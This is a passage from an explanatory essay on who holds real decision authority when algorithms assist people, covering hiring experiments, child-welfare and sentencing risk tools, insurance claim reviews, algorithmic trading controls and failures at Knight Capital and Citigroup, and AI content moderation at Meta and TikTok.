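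A rough calculation from the averages supports him. Recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations from the better AI. Accuracy fell by almost 11 points, which implies that about 8 of those rejections corrected an error and about 18 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The group with the near-perfect AI provides stronger evidence. Dell'Acqua had told them that its recommendations were right in more than 99 percent of cases, and they still rejected about 15 percent. So "asleep at the wheel" describes the recruiters' level of effort better than their willingness to follow the AI.

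Collins also doubts that the experiment would replicate. The instructions for the two imperfect systems differed only in a few phrases, such as "very well" instead of "well" and 85 percent instead of 75, and nobody can tell which of these changed the recruiters' behavior. He has more confidence in the findings on time and effort than in those on accuracy, which seems right. The findings on effort matter most for decision authority, because recruiters with the better system gave themselves less chance to find out when it was wrong.

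The applications were also short enough to read in under a minute. The HBS AI Institute, a Harvard Business School research group that has looked back at the experiment, asks what happens to oversight now that AI agents write code and run multi-step workflows unattended. A supervisor who receives only the end product of such a workflow has far more to check than a recruiter with one résumé, and would probably find it easier to skip the check.

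### People who overruled the system

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combined records from several public services into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the screen labeled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

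The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, and left out cases in which the law or an open investigation had already determined the decision.

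The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71 percent of the cases that the correct calculation put in the mandatory group, up from 58 percent before.

The workers also noticed many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

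Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. The gap shows some ability to spot the error, but workers still investigated most of these cases unnecessarily. Outside the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw little sign that workers corrected overestimates. One possible reason is that missing a child in danger is worse than making an unneeded visit, so workers have little reason to question a high score.

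Several features of the job probably helped. Call workers heard the call itself and could open the original records, which were still correct. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would do as well. Bainbridge's argument suggests that they would not, unless the county trained them to decide without the score. The study also looks back at an accident, so it cannot separate the effects of these features. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

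In 2002 Virginia introduced a tool to identify the quarter of nonviolent offenders least likely to commit another felony, and recommended that judges keep them out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. Judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared otherwise very similar defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The tool therefore influenced decisions, but judges followed its recommendation for leniency in only 44 percent of cases.

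Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more often, and the tool gave a defendant 13 points for being under 30, compared with 9 points for having been in jail or prison five times or more. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After courts began using the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

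This discretion weakened the results, at least by the state's own measure. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and neither did reoffending, which may have risen by about one percentage point. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration rates. But a departure from the score is not necessarily an error. The tool predicted reoffending, and a judge who shows leniency to a 19-year-old may fully accept the prediction and still think the defendant deserves less blame.

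### When is it good judgment to defer?

The recruiters were selecting only for mathematical ability and had little information that the algorithm lacked, so Collins is right that most of them should have accepted its recommendations. The call workers had information that was missing from their tool or incorrect in it, and the judges had goals that their tool left out. In those two settings, people who always deferred to the tool would have ignored information or goals that the decision needed.

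Deferring to an automated system can be sensible in each case and still leave nobody watching the system as a whole. If the call workers had accepted every score because the tool usually outperformed them, they would have been right most of the time until the inputs went wrong, and then they would have accepted the wrong scores too. A clerk who relies on a model because she has checked its record has to keep checking, since the model or the cases it handles may change. She also has to keep enough skill to recognize a bad answer, and she gets little practice if she always defers.

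Auditing scores in bulk may guard against such failures better than reversing individual decisions. An engineer who audited a month of scores could have found the county's data fault without taking part in any decision. That would protect families from the error, but it would also move authority from the staff who take the calls to the engineers who test the software.

### A human in the loop for 1.2 seconds

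None of this helps if the supervisor has no time to look at each case. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organization ProPublica described a system at Cigna, an American health insurer, that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with many others. According to internal documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the reviews came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

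At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. The doctors had jobs, medical training and the formal authority to approve a claim, but nobody can read a patient's record in about a second, so they are a clear example of nominal supervisors. The figure is an average from one company's process and doesn't show how carefully other insurers review claims.

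Many laws rely on a person's presence to make automated decisions acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents on the subject. European data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State asks for "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition.

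Green sees why governments like rules that require a person to review an algorithm's output. Officials who apply public policy to individuals have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm seems to provide the consistency and a human reviewer the flexibility. In his view, the compromise fails because most research finds that people cannot reliably do what the rules ask of them. The rules then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to its human reviewer.

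Green's first claim goes somewhat too far. The call workers in Allegheny County did catch errors, and judges in Virginia did use their discretion, even if it did not reduce crime. The evidence shows that oversight works in some workplaces and fails in others, and a law that merely requires a human does not distinguish between them. Green's second claim still holds, and the evidence also supports his remedy. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, and to present evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. Under such a rule, before any court used the tool, Virginia would have had to consider whether it wanted to punish people more severely for being young.

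Green's proposal would also return some authority over goals to people outside the agency, which better training for reviewers would not do. But public approval can become a formality too, particularly if only the agency and its supplier understand the evidence.

### Who takes the blame?

People with formal authority also have to consider what will happen to them if a decision turns out badly. A judge can suffer far more from releasing someone who commits a new crime than from detaining someone unnecessarily. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how judges' concern for their legitimacy affects their use of risk scores before trial. A score can protect a judge, but it can also discredit a judge who relied on it if it misrepresents the defendant.

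Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright infers that the recommendations led to less serious consequences for judges who made mistakes, because they could share responsibility for them.

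Stevenson and Doleac found something similar with a second Virginia tool, for sex offenders. The state designed it only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24 percent after its introduction. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made a lenient sentence easier to defend. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but if it is correct, the tool helped judges give the lenient sentences they already wanted to give, without adding to what they knew about the risk. In that sense, it increased their real authority.

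Supervisors further down an organization are more likely to take the blame for an automated decision than to be shielded from it. Green warns that oversight rules let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto the lower-level staff who operate it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and those who built it.

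One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced because of automation. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public account focused on those mistakes rather than on the system that had left the pilots unprepared. An insurer's doctor or a loan clerk works under far less dramatic conditions, but also signs refusals based on a threshold someone else chose, and the letter doesn't name that person.

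## Who decides in algorithmic trading?

Unlike a loan clerk, who sees each refusal before it goes out, people in algorithmic trading usually see an order only after the program has sent it. They therefore have to exercise their authority before or after the program decides.

Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that under European rules, trading is algorithmic if a computer program determines any single detail of an order other than where to send it, even when a person intervenes. The legal term therefore doesn't show who decides, because it covers both a program that picks shares by itself and a trader who picks the shares and leaves only the timing to software. Under this definition, the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, considers professional trading without algorithms the exception, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory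 Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

### From strategy to execution

A fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares of one company in a day might have a broker whose program aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades in the share, weighted by trade size. If 8 percent of a normal day's trading happens in the first half hour, the program plans to sell about 8,000 shares in that time. At 200 shares per order, it will send about 500 orders during the day. The fund and the broker decide what to sell, how much and over what period, and the program chooses the moment and price of each order.

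The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, distinguishes order execution algorithms, which submit orders once an investment decision has been made, from investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell. A firm that trades with its own money may use both, and then nobody there decides to sell a particular share. Its staff set the conditions for selling earlier, perhaps months before the sale.

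RTS 6, which also applies in Britain, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorize each new trading algorithm and every substantial update. Before the algorithm starts, the firm must limit its positions, the value and number of its orders, and the number of exchanges it can use. Once it is running, the firm's systems must automatically block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. They must also disable a strategy after a fixed number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm can send a blocked order only if its risk staff check it and a designated person authorizes it.

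| Power | Who usually holds it | When they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the strategy | Traders, researchers and engineers, with authorization from a manager's designee | Before trading |
| Setting position and loss limits | Managers and risk staff | Before trading, with later adjustments |
| Choosing the timing, price and size of each order | The program | Within milliseconds |
| Blocking an order that breaks a limit | Software, using limits that people set | Before the order leaves the firm |
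| Stopping the program | The trader in charge, risk staff or others with access to the switch | Seconds or minutes after a problem starts |

The last of these powers depends on what RTS 6 calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its orders that have not yet led to a trade, on any or all exchanges. ESMA specifies that a single decision by the firm should be enough. The firm must also know which program, trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything else. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must have access to the kill functionality or be able at any time to reach someone who does.

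A kill switch cannot undo a completed trade. If a faulty program has already bought a million shares, the firm owns them and may have to sell at a loss. Stopping the program can also cause harm, for example if the firm has bought one stock but has not yet made the sale meant to offset the risk.

### How many people does trading still employ?

The best-known figure on trading jobs comes from a single desk at Goldman Sachs. Harvard SEAS's *An economy of algorithms* (2017) reports a talk that Martin Chavez, a senior executive at the bank, gave at a Harvard symposium in January 2017. Chavez said that in 2000 the bank had 600 people making markets in US stocks, which means quoting prices at which they were willing to buy and sell. By the time of the talk, he said, it had "two people and a lot of software".

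Other reports give different figures. Business Insider had earlier put the remaining number at fewer than ten, citing a Credit Suisse report that followed a conversation with Chavez. In April 2018 Goldman's president, David Solomon, said that a Goldman trading desk had gone from 500 people to three over 15 to 20 years, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman trading desk that once had 500 people is down to three* (2018). All these numbers come from Goldman's own executives, who were describing the bank's progress in technology.

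They also leave out the people who built and maintained the software. MIT Technology Review (2017), which helped spread the figure, reported that 200 engineers supported the programs. If all 200 worked for that desk, its staff fell from 600 to 202, or by about two-thirds rather than more than 99 percent. The fall was larger if the desk already had engineers in 2000. About 9,000 people across the bank, a third of its staff, were engineers. Chavez added that one engineer could replace four traders in currency trading. Solomon mentioned that more employees now worked on regulation, an example of the new tasks Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

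Part of the decline at Goldman may also reflect business that moved to principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and have their own traders and engineers. In the speech *Frenemies at the gates*, Jackson (2026) described these firms as both competitors and customers of banks. According to a summary of the speech by Financial Institutions News, they have largely replaced banks in trading ordinary shares.

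The Goldman figures are good evidence of labor displacement among one bank's market makers, but they are eight or nine years old. They cannot show whether the securities industry as a whole employs fewer people, since neither Chavez nor Solomon counted the industry's total employment or the staff of quantitative trading firms. The change in decision authority is clearer, since people set the desk's quoted prices in 2000 and software set nearly all of them by 2017.

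### Knight Capital could not stop in time

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The most detailed description of its failure on August 1, 2012 is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

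Knight's order router split each customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders. An old function called Power Peg remained on the router's servers, although Knight had stopped using it in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

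In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that switched on Power Peg, an old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that signal reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.

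The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. RTS 6, written later, requires warnings of unexpected trading to appear within five seconds, enough time for Knight's router to make about 7,400 trades at its average speed.

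Knight's staff had some warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, one of the firm's systems sent 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The firm's monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

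Staff then searched for the cause while the router was still sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse.

The SEC criticized Knight for not giving its technical staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Such guidance matters because staff need much less information to stop a system than to repair it. Knight's staff didn't have to know about Power Peg to see that the firm was acquiring billions of dollars in shares that nobody had ordered. But disconnecting the router would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders, which may help explain why the staff tried to repair it first.

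An automatic stop would have avoided that choice. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working block at $2 million would have acted almost immediately. The firm already had a similar control for one trading group, which automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

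### Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings

At Citigroup's London trading company in May 2022, a trader made the original mistake. Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, covers the company's earlier problems with its controls in more detail.

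A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked the size in only one field, which displayed −58,000,000 and looked right. A data feed was down, so the software had used −1 as the price of each unit to calculate that figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

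At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed all at once with one click. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What stopped the orders | Number of orders | Value |
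|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refusal by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspension after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

These automatic controls stopped about 94 percent of the basket by value. The execution program spread its sales over the day, so it sold only a small part of the rest in the first minutes. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. While it was selling, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close.

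The employees monitoring for such errors did not stop this one. The desk that normally monitored these trades was unstaffed because of planned leave, and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff called around the firm and read the news to find out why the market was falling, and did not realize at first that Citigroup was selling. A second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the monitoring desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the sales had ended.

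The trader noticed the problem at 09:07, when another screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Human override eventually worked, but only after about 14 minutes and through the person who had made the mistake.

The Citigroup case suggests that the power to overrule a machine does not always make people safer supervisors. Citigroup's trader used it to dismiss correct warnings, although call workers in Allegheny County used it to correct bad scores. The soft blocks depended on one busy person reading hundreds of lines, most of which did not state the main problem. The one warning about the basket's total value couldn't display that value, again because of missing data.

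A hard block on the total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but nobody had introduced one in London. The execution system also suspended orders in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, staff raised this threshold from 5 to 15 percent and did not review it again until after the incident. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

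The two regulators fined the company about £61.6 million in total. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the company about its trading controls since 2018, as had the company's own auditors and compliance staff.

### What the FCA found in 2025

The Knight and Citigroup cases became public because something went badly wrong. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes more ordinary practice at ten principal trading firms of different sizes. The FCA read the firms' latest RTS 6 self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data, and met with firms about particular points.

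The FCA found that governance had improved since an earlier review in 2018. Most firms kept complete lists of their algorithms, and in many cases several departments had to approve an algorithm before it could be used. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Others had outdated policies, lists that did not name who could operate an algorithm, or no clear record of who was responsible for certain limits. In many firms, teams developed algorithms globally and the British office approved them for local use, so that office can have formal authority over an algorithm whose purpose and design were decided in another country.

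All ten firms had adequate controls to block orders before they reached the market, but their testing varied more. Some firms ran their algorithms through a wide range of simulated crises and kept adding recent ones, while others tested only a few situations. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the algorithms. Under RTS 6, a firm is fully responsible for software it buys, but it may still lack the knowledge to question the supplier's choices.

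In some firms, compliance staff knew enough to challenge the developers and did so before the firm deployed an algorithm. In others, they had weaker technical knowledge and could do little to challenge how the firm traded. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have only "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work, but enough authority to challenge the people responsible. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, staff with that authority but little understanding will tend to approve what the developers propose.

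The review is limited as evidence because the FCA reports what "some" or "many" firms did, without numbers, and drew much of its evidence from the firms' own documents. It also did not publish how quickly any of them could stop a faulty algorithm, which was decisive at Knight. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request that September, the FCA disclosed that it had required formal assurances of progress from two of the firms and had sent no further data requests since the review.

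### What do learning models and AI agents decide in 2026?

Some trading algorithms already had machine-learning capabilities in 2017, according to MIT Technology Review, and a year later Solomon spoke of Goldman's "enormous investment" in the technology. Regulators now describe wider use. ESMA included AI in its February 2026 briefing because of the technology's extended use in algorithmic trading. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates*, reported a warning from the Bank of England and the PRA. The Dutch markets regulator went further and warned that AI and multi-agent systems can steer prices autonomously, according to RegAlert's *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets* (2026).

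Trading firms disclose little about what they let these systems decide. The regulators' statements are good evidence that firms use AI in trading, but they do not establish that any firm lets an AI agent choose its own strategy or raise its own risk limits.

Learning models change what a manager can check when approving an algorithm. If an engineer writes a rule to sell when a price falls by 2 percent, a manager can read it and object. With a learning model, engineers choose the data and the objective function, and training produces the rule, which may be too complicated for anyone to read. The law firm Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that ESMA, in a non-binding briefing, expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That standard would be demanding for the compliance teams in the FCA's review that already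 struggled with conventional algorithms.

RTS 6 requires someone to authorize a substantial update, but a model that continues to learn while trading could gradually change its behavior without an engineer ever submitting one. Fixed limits would still restrain it, since a block on orders above $1 million applies whether a person, a written rule or a learning model produced the order.

### Goals, single decisions and override

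People at trading firms still set the goals by choosing the strategies, the objective functions and the amount of money at risk. They have strong reasons to pay attention because the firm bears the losses. They have less real authority when they buy an algorithm they do not understand or leave an old limit in place. For 45 minutes, Knight's router sent orders that served none of the firm's current goals. Each firm also sets goals only for its own trading, so the combined result of many programs may be one that nobody chose, such as a sudden fall in prices like the flash crash of 2010 or collusion that the programs learned without any human agreement.

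Software has taken over nearly all the individual decisions about the timing, price and size of trades, and at some firms it also decides what to buy. It would be impractical for people to make these decisions again at anything like today's speed. People lose only a modest amount of authority when software executes an order, because a person still decides what to sell and how much in total. They lose more with an investment program, where a person may never consider the particular trade.

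Override is the least secure of the three powers. Every firm under RTS 6 must have a kill switch. A bank that gives a trading firm access to an exchange must also apply its own limits and be able to stop the firm's orders, and exchanges can halt trading in a share. But people took about 14 minutes to stop Citigroup's sales and about 45 to stop Knight's orders, while automatic blocks act before an order leaves the firm. The most effective override in this sector is therefore a limit that someone sets in advance. It works only if that person chooses a sensible figure, connects it to the software that sends the orders, and reviews it when conditions change.

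## Who decides what stays online in content moderation?

A trading firm pays for its software's mistakes, but when a social media platform's software wrongly deletes a post, most of the loss falls on the person who wrote it. The platform may never learn of the mistake unless that person complains. Users therefore depend on someone at the company having the time to look at the post and the power to restore it.

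### One video through the pipeline

*Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026) reports a former TikTok moderator's complaint that the company's automated systems often mistake two fingers pointed like a pistol for a real gun. A video of a teenager jokingly making this gesture at a friend could therefore be mistaken for a threat with a firearm, which the platform's policy bans.

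A policy team wrote the ban, and a few people on such a team can affect a very large number of users. Hannah Byrne, profiled by The Intercept (2024), spent two years on Meta's counterterrorism team and helped write a policy that applies to the company's more than 3 billion users.

The software learns a policy mostly from videos that reviewers have already labeled as allowed or forbidden. Engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to reproduce those labels. If the reviewers often labeled toy guns as threats, the classifier will probably do the same.

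In the next step, according to Meta (2022), a model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and separate enforcement software acts on the prediction. Suppose the model estimates a 92 percent chance that the teenager's video breaks the rule, and the software deletes everything above 90 percent. The software then deletes the video before anyone at the company has watched it. If the threshold were 95 percent, the video would go to a reviewer, who would probably recognize the joke.

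The threshold also determines how many reviewers the platform needs. If 100,000 videos a day score between 90 and 95 percent and the estimates are accurate, deleting them all automatically would remove about 7,500 that break no rule. Having people watch each of the 100,000 for 30 seconds would take about 830 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. A platform that dismisses those reviewers has to delete harmless videos, leave harmful ones up or find a more accurate model.

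Platforms hope that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, will be more accurate than older classifiers. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* explains that older classifiers struggle with satire and changing language. Engineers can also give a language model the policy text, so a policy writer might change decisions by rewording a rule, without waiting for newly labeled examples. Human decisions still matter because Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past rulings in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

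| Step | Who can change the result for this video | Who can change it for all videos |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nobody, unless the company makes an exception | Policy team and the executives above it |
| Training labels | Nobody, because they come from earlier videos | Staff who select and correct the labels; reviewers as a group |
| Classifier or language model | Nobody | Engineers who retrain it; managers who replace it |
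| Threshold | Nobody | Engineers and managers in charge of enforcement |
| Human review | The reviewer, if the video reaches one | Nobody directly |
| Appeal | A second reviewer, or software | Policy team, if it changes the rule afterwards |

The people in the last column rarely see the video, and the reviewer who sees it can usually affect only that video. Copies are an exception because Meta's software also acts on new posts that closely match one the company has already found to break its rules. A single wrong decision can therefore spread to other posts. Meta gives the example of an image with a false health claim that becomes true when two words are changed. Software has trouble telling the two versions apart.

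A small number of Facebook and Instagram cases go through one more stage of appeal, before an independent Oversight Board that Meta set up. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy advice.

A manager can change moderation decisions for all users by replacing the model, because two models can classify the same joke differently even under the same policy and threshold. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, The Decoder reports.

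Even insiders can find it hard to trace a decision. Meta employees quoted in Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) described a mix of language models and older classifiers in which thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the software classifies and ranks posts. Some decisions come from outside the company. When accounts supporting President Lula da Silva disappeared from Instagram before Brazil's 2026 runoff election, Meta said that most of its removals in the country followed court orders or election rules.

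### How many moderators have lost their jobs?

On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies to review content. These companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* puts the contract workforce in the thousands, but Meta did not say how many people it would cut.

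The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. Other outlets' summaries of the report differ on when the replacement happened. The Decoder dates it to 2025, heise says only that it had already happened, and Social Media Today (2026) describes it as the current state. Social Media Today also omits that the 90 percent target applies only to some types of content, which makes the target appear to cover all content.

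In March 2026, Meta promised to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests. If models had replaced half the requests by the end of 2025, much of the change came before that promise, and some certainly did. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Meta wrote in May 2025 that language models were outperforming people in selected policy areas and that it used them to clear posts it was confident broke no rules.

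These percentages measure task substitution, since each review request is a unit of work. Figures for jobs are more scattered. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, reports that 720 jobs were at risk at a single Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI. It also reports that more than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their data-labeling work when Meta ended a contract in February 2026.

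TikTok has cut moderation staff in several European cities. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports cuts of 150 people on the German team in Berlin and 300 in London, both in the summer of 2025. LBC reports more than 400 jobs at risk in London. For the Dublin cuts announced on July 1, 2026, Israel (2026) reports 667 jobs, but NDTV Profit's *TikTok Confirms Indonesia Layoffs, Plans 300 Job Cuts In Dublin* (2026) reports about 300. The lower figure is net of new roles, which probably explains most of the gap. TikTok had already announced nearly 300 cuts in Dublin less than a year earlier.

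Sky News learned that agency workers in other countries would replace some of the London moderators, so machines did not take all of these jobs. Those moderators still lost their jobs, but the occupation shrank by less than the job losses in London. A moderator in another country may also know less about British slang or politics, so local knowledge can be lost even where a person still makes the decision.

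TikTok defends its plans by citing the share of removals that it automates. According to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection. The remainder could be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The figure does not show that 97 percent of moderation needs no people, because it leaves out every video that a moderator watched and decided to keep, and every harmful video that nobody found.

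British members of Parliament asked TikTok for better evidence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, said the company had referred to evidence that its changes would improve moderation but never presented "any credible data", Nation.Cymru reports. TikTok replied that her account was inaccurate.

### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

In November 2026, several Meta employees told The Guardian anonymously that AI was deleting large numbers of posts by mistake. Meta responded that in tests, its newest systems made on average 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no description of how Meta ran these tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and no independent check of the results.

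Meta had made larger claims in March, when it said that one system caught twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Such posts probably follow recognizable patterns, so the result may not carry over to political speech. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it, according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). This is a reasonable test, but it depends on keeping enough experienced reviewers.

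The employees described teams that had lost half or even two-thirds of their members. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, one said Meta was dismissing both low-paid contractors and the full-time staff who handled harder cases. They also said the systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it much harder to reach a person who can reverse a mistake, even if they know someone at the company.

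Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong in every language. A model might get 8 percent wrong in the languages that make up nine-tenths of all posts, but 15 percent wrong in the rest. Its overall error rate would be 8.7 percent, 13 percent lower than the reviewers', but people who post in the smaller languages would face 50 percent more errors than before. Total errors would also rise if Meta used the faster system to make over 15 percent more decisions.

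Meta could settle part of the dispute by publishing its error rates by language and subject. The employees have not shown how often the systems fail, or that the reviewers those systems replaced did better on the same posts. The employees work close to the problem, but people tend to hear about the cases that went wrong.

Repro Uncensored, an independent group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Of these, 514 were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 on those platforms in all of 2025. Arab48 compares all 657 with the 210, which overstates the increase. The group can record only cases it hears about, so the count may have risen because the group became better known. An entry on its list also doesn't establish that the removal was wrong or that AI caused it.

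The group's data on appeals are more relevant to override. It could document a reply in only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it does not know whether a person wrote any of those replies. eDiscovery Today (2026), a trade blog, describes users who received a notice that they could not request another review. Meta's stated policy is that people make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but this does not help users whose appeals never reach that person.

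European Union law requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and the number of decisions they reverse after complaints. Users there can also take disputes to a certified body outside the company. Reversal rates from these sources would be better evidence than either side's account, but they can be misleading. If software handles the appeals and repeats the original mistakes, the reversal rate could be low even when many removals are wrong. Outside bodies see only the disputes that users think are worth pursuing.

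In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board leaders Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw benefits in Meta's plan, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and offered to assess the systems independently. They wanted to see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, which a single average would not show.

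### Did reviewers have any authority to lose?

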